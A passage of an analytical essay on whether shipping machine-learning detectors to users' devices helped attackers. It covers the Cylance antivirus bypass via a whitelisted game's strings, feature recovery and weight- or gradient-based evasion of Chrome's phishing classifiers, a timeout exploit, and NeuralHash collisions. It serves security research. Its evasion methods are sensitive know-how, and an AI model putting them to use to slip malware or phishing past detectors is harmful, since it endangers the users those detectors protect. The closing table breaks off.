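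Three days later Cylance announced three kinds of changes, which SearchSecurity quotes. It had added controls to the parser, the code that reads a file and extracts its features, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It had strengthened the model to detect when certain features became "proportionally overweight". It had also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. These changes alter the detector but don't make it harder to reverse engineer. Ashkenazy had thought a proper repair would require Cylance to make reverse engineering harder, as well as depend much less on strings and retrain and revalidate the model.

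Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, expected retraining to be quick. Ashkenazy doubted it, telling Vice that the bias towards games was there for a reason. The detector had been raising false alarms on games, and some might return if Cylance removed the bias. Any vendor faces this trade-off when it moves a threshold, but here an attacker could exploit the bias that had been added to reduce false alarms.

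In the CERT Coordination Center's warning, Spring and Householder expected the patch to stop the strings used in the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but they could not tell whether it covered all the easy variants. They also judged that attackers could still use the remaining features to bypass the product. This is plausible, but they based it on an analogy rather than an attack on the patched product, so it is unclear how much extra work a new bypass would have taken.

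By 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance had corrected its cloud scoring, with new software for customers' computers to follow within days. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they had no way to check. Besides letting outsiders study the model, shipping it made it slower to fix. A vendor can correct a model on its own server once for everyone, but an old copy on a customer's machine stays vulnerable until the update arrives. Computers on isolated networks, which had the most to gain from a local model, would probably be among the last to get the update.

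BlackBerry, which had paid $1.4 billion for Cylance, has since sold it to Arctic Wolf, a security company in Minnesota. SC Media's *Cylance offloaded to Arctic Wolf for 160m* gives the price as $160 million, and SecurityBrief US's *Arctic Wolf completes acquisition of Blackberry's Cylance* (2025) reports that the sale closed in early February 2025.

The product, now called Aurora Protect Desktop, still scores files on the device, but only as a fallback. Arctic Wolf's *Architecture* explains that the company's cloud services normally supply the score, and that each computer keeps "a secondary copy of the model" for when it cannot reach them. Administrators still see a numerical score. Arctic Wolf's *Unsafe and abnormal files* gives the range as 1 to 100, with 60 and above counting as unsafe, so a high score is now a bad sign. Arctic Wolf also sells the detection engine to other companies to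 build into their own products, and its *Aurora Engine* advertises that the engine analyses files without a cloud connection.

### Which exposure mattered

The model's weights seem to have helped Ashkenazy and Zini least, although a white-box attacker would normally value them most. They do not describe using the weights to calculate which changes would most help a file evade detection, and they say they are not experts in machine learning. They took the name of a game and the list of hashed strings from the model file. The list let them cut the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes, but the full text had already worked.

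The name was far more valuable, and the detector probably didn't need it to score files. If Cylance had replaced the names on its whitelist with numbers, the researchers would have known that some programs received special treatment but not which ones. The researchers say they confirmed that the name belonged to a real game by asking a child. With only numbers, they might still have identified the programs, but they would have needed another method.

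The researchers also gained important knowledge of the model's features. There were 7,000 of them, and the task looked overwhelming until the researchers read the code that handled strings. After that, they only had to find the right text. This supports the claim by Liang and colleagues, who bypassed Chrome's phishing classifier, that features are the most useful thing an attacker can know.

The researchers didn't need the visible scores to see that their change worked on Mimikatz. It moved the file almost from one end of the scale to the other, so a verdict without a score would have shown the success just as well. The scores were more useful for files that the product still caught, because they showed that the added text had helped, but not enough. Adding more of it got another 18 or 19 files through. The scores could have been much more important against a detector with a weaker bias,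 where each change moves the score only slightly.

Free local testing wasn't essential to the discovery either. The first attempt with the game's text succeeded, and rating all 394 files in three versions would take fewer than 1,200 queries, which an outsider could plausibly send to a server. Local testing did keep the work secret from Cylance, which says it learned of the problem on 18 July, the day it became public. If the files had gone through its servers, Cylance could have noticed a stream of known malware coming back with the same text attached and suddenly receiving excellent scores.

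### Whether an outsider could have found the bias

An attacker who had never opened the product could still have guessed that it looked at strings, since malware detectors often do. The attacker could then have taken the strings from one popular harmless program at a time and added them to a malicious file. Testing 500 programs would have taken 500 queries, and a yes-or-no verdict on each would have been enough. The search would probably have ended much sooner, because the researchers later reported that many other games worked just as well as the first. The attacker wouldn't have needed to know which strings counted, since the researchers had used all of the game's strings without knowing that themselves.

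This attack is hypothetical but ordinary. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) accept that a model is easier to attack the more the attacker knows about it, but add that attacks by people who can only submit inputs and read the answers are "readily feasible". They are writing about machine learning in general. If they are right, Cylance's bias was an unusually easy target because it was both large and simple to exploit.

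A few hundred guesses might not have been enough to find the bypass. Cylance's detector had been in use since at least 2015, and Ashkenazy believed that nobody had ever demonstrated an attack of this kind on a security company's model. If guessing would have worked, it is a little surprising that no one had published the result. This is weak evidence, because criminals who found the trick would have kept it to themselves. Using a game's text may also seem obvious only to people who already know about the whitelist.

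The Cylance case is therefore good evidence that exposure made the researchers' work quicker and harder to notice, but it does little to show that the bypass would not have happened without the shipped model. Two people took about a week to find a bypass that worked on most malware, and a name in a file on their own computer let them skip a search. That search would probably not have taken very long, though its length is unknown.

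### The missing second check

Ashkenazy told Vice that the failures came from relying on the model without signatures or other rules to double-check its conclusion. According to Loeb's summary, the researchers thought the whitelist became a deadly flaw only because this second check was missing. Permeh replied that the product did have signatures and hard-coded rules, but that the model took precedence over them. If the model overrides the rules whenever they disagree, they are not much of a check on it.

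A check with the power to block could well have caught these files. The attack added text without changing the malicious code, so a signature that recognised the code should still have matched. Not every signature is that robust. According to Skylight Cyber, changing a single byte of Mimikatz got it past more than half of the rival products, while Cylance's model still caught it. The researchers recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown files and verifying its conclusions by older methods. They admitted that a vendor who did this would have to maintain several systems and would lose much of the appeal of a model that rarely needs updating.

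This is a strong point for the flaw view, since a bias that outsiders could read would have done far less damage if something else had been able to overrule it. But it concerns how much harm the bypass did, while the exposure claim concerns how the researchers found it, so both can be true. Ashkenazy's predictions about four other vendors would help to separate them, though he and Zini had not tested any of those vendors' products. In SearchSecurity, he said he expected the products of Symantec and Trend Micro to be safe from this kind of attack because they relied less on machine learning. He suspected that those of Deep Instinct and Endgame would be bypassed by the same process, though probably not by the same trick.

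## What the browser gave the researchers who evaded Chrome's phishing classifier

Google argued for putting a classifier in the browser before Chrome had scam warnings. Chromium Blog's *All About Safe Browsing* (2012) gave the short life of phishing pages as one reason, and added that local analysis meant Google didn't have to learn which sites people visited.

Chrome downloads the model from Google when it starts and periodically checks for newer versions, according to Chromium's *Safe Browsing*. Chromium is the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, so anyone can read the code that extracts features and computes a score, although the model is a separate download.

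### Rules, weights and the threshold

In a study published in 2016, Liang and colleagues reverse-engineered Chrome's phishing classifier, a logistic regression built from 2,130 rules. Each rule had a weight, and every rule except the first combined one to four features. Seven kinds of feature described the page's address, such as its domain name. Twelve kinds described the page's structure, such as whether it had a password box and what fraction of its links led to other sites. The remaining features were words and phrases of up to five words.

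Each feature took a value from 0 to 1. A yes/no feature was worth 1 if the page had it and 0 if it didn't, while a fraction kept its own value. The classifier multiplied together the values of all the features in a rule, multiplied the result by the rule's weight, and added up the rules. A comment in Chromium's code describes the same calculation for a single rule. As a formula:

L = w₁ + w₂·v₂ + w₃·v₃ + … + w₂₁₃₀·v₂₁₃₀

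Each w is a rule's weight, and each v is the product of that rule's feature values. A rule with two yes/no features therefore counted only if the page had both. The first rule had no features, so its weight was a constant that applied to every page.

The total, L, is the log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds that the page is phishing. Chrome converted it to a score between 0 and 1:

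score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

It treated a page as phishing if the score was 0.5 or more. L = 0 gives a score of exactly 0.5, so a page counted as phishing whenever the weights added up to at least zero.

Liang and colleagues printed a weight of +2.524 for a rule with one feature and −1.269 for a rule with two. Without the constant, a page that triggered only the first rule would have an L of 2.524 and a score of 0.93, far above the threshold. If the page also triggered the second rule, L would drop to 1.255 and the score to 0.78. Another rule with the same negative weight would bring L to −0.014 and the score to just under 0.50, so the page would pass even though it still had the feature that made it look suspicious.

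### Why hashing did not hide the features

Google had tried to keep the features secret. Like Cylance's list of strings, they appeared in the model only as hashes, here computed with SHA-256, a standard public function that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. Chromium's `client_model.proto`, the public description of the model's format, sets out a list of hashes followed by rules, each with a weight and pointers to entries in the list. Someone who opened the model could therefore see that a rule had a weight of +2.524, but not which features it referred to.

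But the browser had to match real pages against the list, which it did by hashing each feature of the open page and looking for the same hash in the model. Anyone with the browser could do the same with any text. An attacker who suspected that a word was a feature could hash it and check the list, and a match confirmed the guess.

Guessing works when there are few enough possibilities to try, so it can find a password that is a dictionary word but not a long random one. The classifier's features had to be things that appear on real web pages, so they came from a limited stock of domain names, words and phrases.

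The model had 1,009 distinct features. Liang and colleagues read 14 of them directly from the browser's code and had to guess the other 995. They found 69 features in five minutes on a desktop computer by trying a list of about 8,000 domain endings (such as .com), and several hundred in about 20 minutes with a database of more than two million web addresses. Using ordinary text in seven languages, they identified 292 of the model's 432 words and phrases in under nine hours, then raised that number to 375 by trying combinations of letters and characters.

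Altogether the researchers recovered 815 features, or 80.8%. This let them read 1,807 of the 2,130 rules in full (84.8%) and another 196 in part. They recovered none of the features in the other 127, but few of these rules mattered much. Only two of them were among the 100 rules that most strongly marked a page as legitimate.

Liang and colleagues argue that using only phrases of five words or more would have done little to stop attackers from guessing the features. Trying every five-word combination would take far too long, but an attacker needs only the phrases that occur in real text and can collect those from existing pages. A phrase that appeared nowhere would be safe from guessing but useless for detection. Mixing a secret key into the hashes wouldn't have helped much either, because the browser would have needed the key to match phrases. Cylance's product contained the key to its encrypted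 model for the same reason.

### From the rules to a bypass

Liang and colleagues tested what they had learned on 100 real phishing pages from PhishTank, a public site that collects reports of phishing. One of their two methods was to add features that made a page look legitimate. They took these features from the readable rules with the strongest weights and used the same candidates for every page. Many pages needed only one addition to evade the classifier. The average number of additions was 2.2 for structural features, 2.5 for features of the address and 3.7 for words or phrases.

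The other method was to remove features that made a page look suspicious. This took more care, because one feature could belong to several rules, some of which counted in the page's favour. The researchers wrote a program that recalculated the score after each removal, and it found a set of at most five features to remove from each page. With either method, all 100 pages got past the classifier in what was then the latest version of Chrome.

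One of the pages imitated Chase Bank and scored 0.9986, which corresponds to an L of only about 6.6. Adding six phrases lowered the score to 0.2784, a fall of about 7.5 in L, or 1.25 per phrase. Removing four phrases instead lowered it to 0.4591. A score close to 1 is therefore a poor guide to how many changes a page needs, because the curve maps a wide range of totals to scores within a few hundredths of 1.

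The weights contributed far more here than in the Cylance case. Ashkenazy and Zini found a large bias and exploited it without calculating anything from the weights, whereas Liang and colleagues used the weights to choose what to add and to work out the effect of each removal. They also needed the recovered features.

Having the rules also made testing private. An ordinary copy of Chrome sends a page's address to Google when the page looks suspicious enough, so each failed draft that a phisher tests on the open web could draw attention to the site. A phisher who has the rules can avoid this by computing the scores offline.

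It is less clear that the bypass depended on this knowledge. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer saw only verdicts and needed thousands of queries to get past similar linear filters. But if one to four well-chosen features are usually enough, a phisher might succeed faster by copying large pieces of harmless pages and keeping whatever works. The copied material would probably include some of the strong features, even if the phisher never learned which ones. Liang and colleagues did not try this, though others later attacked the same classifier with less knowledge.

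### The image classifier

The 2016 study ended by proposing deep learning. Liang and colleagues reasoned that a deep neural network passes its inputs through so many layers that an attacker with the whole model still couldn't work out which inputs to change. Google later added such a network to Chrome. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues showed that they could evade it too. Three of them, including Liang, had also worked on the 2016 study.

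The new classifier judges a page by its appearance. Chrome takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and feeds it to a network with 55 hidden layers. The network gives 19 scores, one for a harmless page and 18 for different kinds of phishing. Chrome treats the page as suspicious if any phishing score exceeds its own threshold. Google had hashed the labels, but Miao and colleagues inferred from the network's responses to known phishing pages that the 18 phishing labels probably stand for frequently imitated sites such as Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Netflix.

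Miao and colleagues took the model, a file of just over 3 megabytes, from the memory of a running browser. Google had shipped it in a compact format for phones and other small devices, which supports image classification but not gradient calculation. The researchers therefore rebuilt the network in a format that supports gradients, and checked on 20 pages that the copy produced the same classifications. They then used the gradients to work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores.

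The 2016 argument for deep learning fails here because an attacker who has the parameters can use a computer to calculate which changes lower the score, without understanding why they do. Its premise, that nobody can read a large network as a list of rules, may well be true, but the attacker doesn't need to read the network that way.

Miao and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had caught. All 135 got past it after small changes to their appearance. Preparing the altered image took an average of 10.7 minutes per page on a computer without a graphics processor. The changes were also hard to see. In a test, 23 computer science students correctly pointed out altered areas on 34% of the altered pages, but they also reported alterations on 33% of the unaltered pages.

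The attack relied almost entirely on the model's parameters. Image classifiers are known to take pixels as input, so the researchers had no secret list of features to recover. Liang and colleagues' claim that features are the most useful thing to know applies much better to a classifier based on hidden words and domain names than to one based on a screenshot.

Chrome still used the older classifier alongside the new one, and 20 of the 135 pages had to evade both. Miao and colleagues used the 2016 method for this and found that it still worked seven years after its publication, even though Google had changed the threshold and replaced the model several times in between.

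Miao and colleagues also tried two simple defences. They retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, and it then caught all of the other 85. Separately, they filtered the screenshot to smooth out small irregularities before scoring it, which caught 92 of the 135 (68.1%). These results suggest that part of the weakness came from training the model without such examples. But the researchers did not report how often either defence falsely flagged honest sites.

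A larger problem with the test is that all of the altered pages had been made to fool the old model. An attacker could extract the retrained model from the browser and spend another ten minutes altering each page to fool it. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can adapt to current defences and recommend regular retraining. Retraining might offer more protection if the new model stayed on a server, where attackers couldn't calculate its gradients directly, but nobody tested that here.

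### What was public and what stayed with Google

Google shipped Chrome's phishing model and also published the code around it, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of shipping a model. If the model had stayed on a server, an outsider could still have learned from Chromium which kinds of feature counted, such as words, but not which words or by how much. If Google had shipped the model with closed code, the researchers would presumably have needed more time to find and interpret it. The delay might have been short, since two people soon got through Cylance's obfuscation.

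The open code also made the experiments easier to run. Miao and colleagues didn't want to put working phishing pages on the internet, so they used a server on their own network. Chrome doesn't classify pages from local addresses, so they disabled the local-address check in Chromium and built their own copy of the browser. This let the classifier run on their pages without changing how it classified them.

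Google kept one part of the system on its own servers, and the studies disagree about what it does. Liang and colleagues describe a browser that blocks any page scoring 0.5 or more. According to Miao and colleagues, Chrome reports a suspicious page to Google and blocks it only if Google confirms the suspicion. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) contains both versions. In one passage the browser shows a warning and reports the page at the same time, and in another the server makes the final decision.

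Google's code supports Miao and colleagues. As of November 2025, Chrome displays the warning only if the server's reply identifies the page as phishing or a scam, according to Chromium's *client side detection host* (2020), the file that handles the classifier's results. The Chromium Blog post describes the same sequence, so the server check was already part of the design in 2012, before Liang and colleagues began their work.

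The case that exposure mattered still holds even though attackers could study only half of the system, because the server normally looks only at pages that the browser has already found suspicious. In the Chromium code, if the on-device model passes a page, Chrome usually sends no report. Google's servers can therefore correct a false alarm but not a miss. Apple's second hash had the same limitation.

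Chrome sends reports on a tiny random sample of pages. It also reports some pages regardless of the on-device model's result, mostly for users who have turned on Enhanced Protection. It can send such a report when an online check of the page's address returns a suspicious result, or when the page behaves in certain ways, such as asking to take control of the keyboard. Chrome may then also run its on-device language model. An evasion of the older classifiers is probably less useful against these users than it was in 2016, though nobody has published a measurement of the difference.

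### A classifier that missed most phishing anyway

The evasion studies started with pages that the classifier caught, while Pourmohamad and colleagues measured how many phishing pages it caught. They tested six versions of the classifier that uses addresses, structure and words, from between September 2019 and April 2023, each on 100 new pages from PhishTank. Their headline result is a detection rate of 14%.

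The paper attributes the 14% detection rate to May 2020 in one passage and to the last model tested in another. A chart caption says the classifier missed 96% of phishing pages in May 2020, which would mean it detected only 4%. The last model seems more likely, because the text also describes 14% as an improvement on a much lower figure. The rate doesn't cover the image classifier, which may have done better.

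When the team visited 300 phishing pages in May 2020, Chrome failed to classify 34% of them. The most common known reason, in 37% of these failures, was that the model hadn't loaded. Chrome also stops the check if it can't extract a page's features within half a second, a limit that keeps the check from slowing down browsing. Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed that an attacker can exploit this limit. The attacker needs to know about the limit, which is in the public code, but doesn't need any of the model's weights.

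At a detection rate of 14%, this classifier would miss about six out of seven phishing pages even if their makers knew nothing about it. The makers of those missed pages wouldn't need access to the model to evade it, which seriously weakens the view that shipping the model made Chrome's detection fail in practice.

Exposure may also have caused some of the misses. Many phishers use ready-made kits, and kit writers could have studied Chrome's rules and adjusted their templates. Pourmohamad and colleagues did not examine whether the missed pages contained features that would lower the pages' scores, so their results fit both a weak model and a good model that attackers had learned to evade.

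In their 2016 study, Liang and colleagues describe the test set as the latest 100 real phishing pages from PhishTank, and every page needed at least one change to get past Chrome. The paper doesn't say whether they kept only pages that Chrome already caught, so it can't establish whether the classifier later got worse. If they didn't filter the pages this way, the classifier originally caught all 100, and its performance collapsed within five years, either because phishers adapted or because the model went out of date.

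The 135 pages that Miao and colleagues used make it easier to separate the image classifier's weakness from the effect of exposing the model. The classifier initially caught all of them, but the researchers got all 135 past it once they knew its parameters. Its general tendency to miss phishing can't explain that change. Having the model on the device clearly helped with pages like these, although the experiment can't show whether someone limited to queries would also have succeeded.

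Pourmohamad and colleagues also measured whether Chrome's classifier helped protect other users by alerting Google to new sites for its shared blocklist. They set up harmless imitation phishing sites in groups of 35. In May 2020, Google blocklisted 310 of the 315 sites the team reported directly, as seen from desktop Chrome. It blocklisted only one of the 175 sites it could have learned about only from the browser. The team told Google about the problem in February 2021. Google agreed with the findings and said it was working on improvements.

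By April 2023, with the image classifier in use, Google did much better against ordinary login pages, blocklisting 57 of 105 within a week without anyone reporting them. It was still slow, blocking none in the first half hour and only about 10% in the first hour. Google blocklisted none of the 70 pages that did not show a login form at first, such as those that asked visitors to scan a code.

The team also tested sites that used cloaking, which shows crawlers a harmless page. Google blocklisted only 4 of these 70 sites. Cloaking of this kind shouldn't affect the classifier in the browser, so the drop from more than half to 4 in 70 probably happened on Google's side, when its servers visited the reported addresses and received the harmless page. Pourmohamad and colleagues could not observe the servers, so this is an inference. If it is correct, cloaking got the phishing sites past the part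 of the system that Google had kept private, and it requires no knowledge of any model. Since Chrome waits for the server's confirmation, it may even have classified a cloaked page as phishing and still shown the user no warning.

As of 2026, the April 2023 tests appear to be the most recent published measurements of Chrome's own classifier. Google has since added more ways for the browser to request a server check, so a phishing page that evades the on-device model today may undergo a check that the pages in these studies did not.

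## What Apple devices gave the researchers who broke NeuralHash

Apple built NeuralHash to find copies of photographs that child-safety organisations had already identified as child sexual abuse images. This was a narrower task than that of Cylance's and Chrome's models, which had to recognise threats that nobody had listed. Apple never launched the system and cancelled the plan in December 2022.

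The researchers mostly found collisions, which could make an innocent photo match a known abuse image but wouldn't hide a harmful one, so "bypass" is a poor word for what happened to NeuralHash. Apple never used the system to detect abuse images and never reported anyone because of a false match.

### From a photo to a report

Under Apple's plan, just before a photo went to iCloud, the phone would first run it through a neural network and reduce the result to a 96-bit hash. The aim was for different versions of the same photo to have the same hash, which Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) illustrates with a colour photo and its black-and-white version.

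The phone would then compare the hash with an encrypted database of hashes from known abuse images. Apple used private set intersection, a cryptographic technique for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the others. The phone would do its part of the calculation but couldn't read the result, so neither the user nor anyone who took the phone apart could learn whether a photo matched.

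The phone would put this unreadable result, the hash and a reduced copy of the photo into an encrypted package called a safety voucher, and upload the voucher with the photo. Apple could open vouchers only after an account had passed the threshold of about 30 matches. It relied on threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces and lets anyone with enough of them rebuild it. In Apple's example, any ten of a thousand pieces reveal the secret, but nine reveal nothing. Phones would also send some fake vouchers so that Apple couldn't count matches before an account reached the threshold.

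Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open the vouchers for the account's matching photos but no others. Apple would then run the reduced copies through the second hash, whose details it kept private, and pass them to the human reviewers. If the copies showed abuse, the reviewers would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

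Apple tested NeuralHash by comparing 100 million photos that were not abuse images with the hashes from NCMEC's collection, and got three false matches. About 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced none. Apple then assumed a rate of one false match per million photos and set the number of matches needed to flag an account so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Apple called the safety margin two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate was only about 33 times the measured rate.

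The arithmetic is sound as long as false matches are independent. At a rate of one false match per million photos, a library of 10,000 photos would contain 0.01 false matches on average. The chance of 30 in one account would stay below one in a trillion even for a library of more than five million photos. But photos in a library are often alike. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of reactions to the plan, quotes the researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis on burst shots, the near-identical photos that a phone takes in quick succession. If one photo in a burst falsely matched, others could too. The security blog Educated Guesswork considered Apple's procedure fairly reasonable for accidental matches but useless against someone who creates false matches on purpose.

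### The copy in iOS 14.3

Apple had put NeuralHash on people's phones before it announced what the model was for. According to Gizmodo, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found the model's obfuscated code in iOS 14.3, although Apple planned to start matching images with it in iOS 15. Ygvar published a reconstruction on 18 August 2021. Within a couple of hours, another researcher, Cory Cornelius, had used it to make two unrelated images with the same hash.

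A perceptual hash such as NeuralHash has to give similar pictures similar codes, so anyone who can compute the codes can see how far apart two pictures are. That distance is as useful to an attacker as an exact score from an antivirus program. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so a near miss gives an attacker no information, and a collision would have been very surprising.

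Apple replied that Ygvar had found a generic version, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a critic of the plan, expected that if this version had collisions, the one Apple activated would too. Apple never activated one, so nobody could test his prediction directly, but researchers have since found collisions in two later versions, which supports it.

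According to 9to5Mac, Apple said the algorithm was never meant to be secret, which fits the company's promise that outsiders could inspect the software on the phone. However, Apple had not published the details of NeuralHash and the code was obfuscated, so Ygvar had to reverse-engineer it.

### What a false match could have done

Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* answers "not much". It distinguishes evasion from forgery, in which someone makes an innocent-looking picture that matches a database entry and gets it into another person's photo library. Knowing the algorithm makes both attacks possible.

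The published collision matched one arbitrary picture with another, but a forger would have needed the hash of an image in Apple's database. The forger would also have needed more than 30 forged pictures in the victim's iCloud library, and those pictures would have had to pass the second hash check and then convince a human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher quoted by MacRumors, thought an attacker could only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out.

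Some of these obstacles were weaker than they looked. Educated Guesswork pointed out that encrypting the database would not have kept every entry secret, because anyone who had the algorithm and a known abuse image could compute that image's hash. The second hash would help only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Educated Guesswork guessed that the two had a similar structure and suggested that Apple publish statistics on how often they erred together. In *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Brad Dwyer, co-founder of the computer vision company Roboflow, didn't know how hard it would be to fool both hashes at once. He also thought it would be bad if the system's safety depended on keeping the server's model secret, which is close to Kerckhoffs's objection to secret codebooks.

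The cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubted that Apple had planned the second hash from the start, noting in *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor* (2021) that the original specification didn't mention it. The dates partly support his suspicion, since Apple described the second hash only after the first announcement. According to Educated Guesswork, however, Apple did so in the week before the collision, so it can't have invented the second hash in response to the collision, though it may have added it after earlier criticism. The origin of the second hash hardly affects an attacker's chances, provided that the check works.

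The human reviewers were the most dependable safeguard, because an attacker who knows everything about both hashes still has to show them a picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on ways to establish where images come from, also describes human checks as important wherever a false match could do serious harm. Educated Guesswork expected the reviewers to prevent most false reports to the police, but to cope badly if they had a very large number of pictures to review.

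Apple had no comparable answer to evasion. Educated Guesswork identifies only one countermeasure, keeping NeuralHash secret, which would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. The post adds that Apple assumed no one would seriously try to evade the system, because it examined only photos being uploaded to iCloud and users could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos.

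An attacker gains almost nothing by defeating a detector that anyone can decline to use, which is a good reason to think that exposure did little harm to Apple's plan. The same argument would be a poor defence of a compulsory system, because knowledge of the hash would be far more valuable if users couldn't opt out. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied perceptual hashes because Britain and the European Union have proposed scanning messages on people's devices before encryption.

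On the day of the collision, Schneier (2021) complained more broadly in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that Apple had considered the cryptography but not how people would attack the whole system. This criticism seems too harsh about the defences against forgery, since Apple had described several layers of them by then, but it is fairer about evasion.

### Collisions that people made

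The first artificial collision was crude, but a day later Dwyer reported that such images had already improved significantly. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in 2022 Lukas Struppek and colleagues altered images so slightly that people wouldn't notice, yet each produced the same hash as a different picture. Struppek's team also tried to tell from a hash alone what kind of thing a picture showed, and were right at most 52% of the time in some categories. An attacker who obtained a hash might therefore learn something about a private photo without seeing it.

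These attackers had the whole model. Having the parameters clearly saved them time but may not have been necessary. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) attacked NeuralHash without using its parameters. They argue that weaknesses of this kind are stronger evidence of a fundamental flaw than white-box attacks are.

### Collisions that nobody made

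Two unaltered photos can also have the same hash by chance. Such natural collisions are better evidence about the quality of the hash than deliberate ones, because they occur without an attacker.

Dwyer looked for natural collisions the day after the extraction. He ran NeuralHash on the 1.43 million images in ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Apart from exact duplicates, 595 pairs had the same hash. In nearly all of them, the two images were versions of the same picture, which NeuralHash is supposed to match. Only two pairs were real mistakes: a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a nematode worm.

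Dwyer put the error rate at 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but he counted every pair twice, so the correct figure is about 2 in 1 trillion. He concluded that NeuralHash worked better than he had expected and that Apple's figure of 3 in 100 million was plausible, although the number of hashes in the database was not public.

The 2026 study by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel is much less favourable. They ran NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and found 12 collisions between visibly different pictures, but found none in the same number of photographs without people. Dwyer had already found two exact natural collisions in NeuralHash in 2021, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their work as the first to demonstrate any. Their new contribution was evidence that faces are a particular weakness.

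The researchers compare NeuralHash with an ideal hash, in which every bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An ideal 96-bit hash has 2⁹⁶ possible values. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of photos, the first collision should come after about 2⁴⁸ photos, or 281 trillion. With faces, NeuralHash's first collision came after about 2¹⁶ photos, or 65,000, which is about four billion (2³²) times fewer.

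For photographs without people, each bit was 1 in roughly half of the hashes, but for faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 either less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. Many bits were also correlated, so knowing one helped to predict another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimated that NeuralHash told faces apart only as well as an ideal hash of about 31 bits.

The factor of four billion makes NeuralHash look worse than it is, because any perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes, so the codes for a collection of portraits can't be random. However, even on ImageNet's mixture of subjects, two collisions had turned up in fewer than 2²¹ images.

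Comparing the two collections is more informative. ImageNet produced one collision in about 512 billion pairs, while the faces produced one in 1.7 billion, a rate 300 times as high. At the ImageNet rate, a set of 202,599 photos would contain only 0.04 collisions on average. Finding none among the photographs without people is therefore consistent with a hash that works as Dwyer found, and doesn't show that such collisions never happen.

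*Double Down on Defense* (2026), a study of ways to protect perceptual hashes, found a collision rate of 0% for NeuralHash on unrelated images. This is consistent with the face results, because the study gives its rates to a tenth of a percent, and even among the faces only 24 of 202,599 photos, about 0.01%, were involved in a collision.

The face results are harder to relate to Apple's one-in-a-trillion target because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared every photo with every other, whereas Apple would have compared each photo with a database. If that database had held 100,000 hashes, and faces had collided with its entries as often as they did with each other, about one face photo in 17,000 would have matched by mistake. That is nearly 2,000 times the rate Apple measured, but an account with 10,000 such photos would still have averaged only 0.6 false matches, far below Apple's threshold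 of 30.

So the threshold might have protected most people even if Apple's error rate was badly wrong. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that the threshold and the later checks could reduce false reports substantially. The risk would be greater for someone with thousands of photos of the same few faces, because one false match might make others more likely, though nobody has measured this. Independent researchers have also been unable to test either hash on real abuse images, and the celebrity photos are a narrow sample, mostly of people facing the camera.

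The study also found that NeuralHash missed about two thirds of the photos that the researchers considered duplicates or near-duplicates, giving them different hashes. Some of these were separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, though, and Apple had designed NeuralHash to recognise copies of a single image. The researchers also counted only identical hashes as matches, although they understood Apple's documents to allow for close ones. Both choices probably made the miss rate higher than it would have been in Apple's system.

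Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all of their results and was investigating solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, although the company hasn't disclosed what it is for.

### A replacement that nobody had read

For their main experiments, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used a copy of NeuralHash that they had extracted from an iPhone running iOS 16.2. They had the model's parameters but didn't use them. They computed hashes and looked for identical ones, which requires only the ability to run the model.

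Apple replaced the NeuralHash model on its Mac computers around the end of 2023, without explanation. Nobody had reverse-engineered the new model, but public software could still run it from the files on a Mac, so the researchers repeated their search for collisions. They again found 12 among the ordinary face photos and none among the photographs without people. The new model did worse on blurred faces, producing more than 1,000 collisions among the most heavily blurred, up from 270 with the old model.

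Outsiders could therefore get almost everything this attack required from a model they could not read. They needed to see the hashes and compute a few hundred thousand of them without Apple's permission. Encrypting the parameters would not have helped as long as the device still produced hashes for anyone who requested them. The replacement did protect Apple against attackers who needed to understand the network, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel considered its inner workings impossible to manipulate for the time being.

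Apple carefully designed its system so that the phone couldn't determine whether a photo matched the database. Hiding that result didn't prevent researchers from finding collisions, because they only had to compare two hashes with each other.

The same experiment on Microsoft's PhotoDNA shows that leaked code can also allow unrestricted queries, even without a model on the customer's device. More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, which has no neural network, to find abuse images. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but the leaked code lets anyone compute a PhotoDNA hash without knowing how the calculation works. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used this code, and they report that their results hold for the version now in use.

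PhotoDNA's hashes are 1,152 bits long, so different pictures almost never have identical ones. PhotoDNA counts two pictures as a match if their hashes are close enough. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how close they must be, so the researchers tried two limits from a range that an earlier study had recommended. The table compares the results on the same 202,599 face photos.

| Hash | False matches | Photos hashed before the first | Near-duplicates missed |
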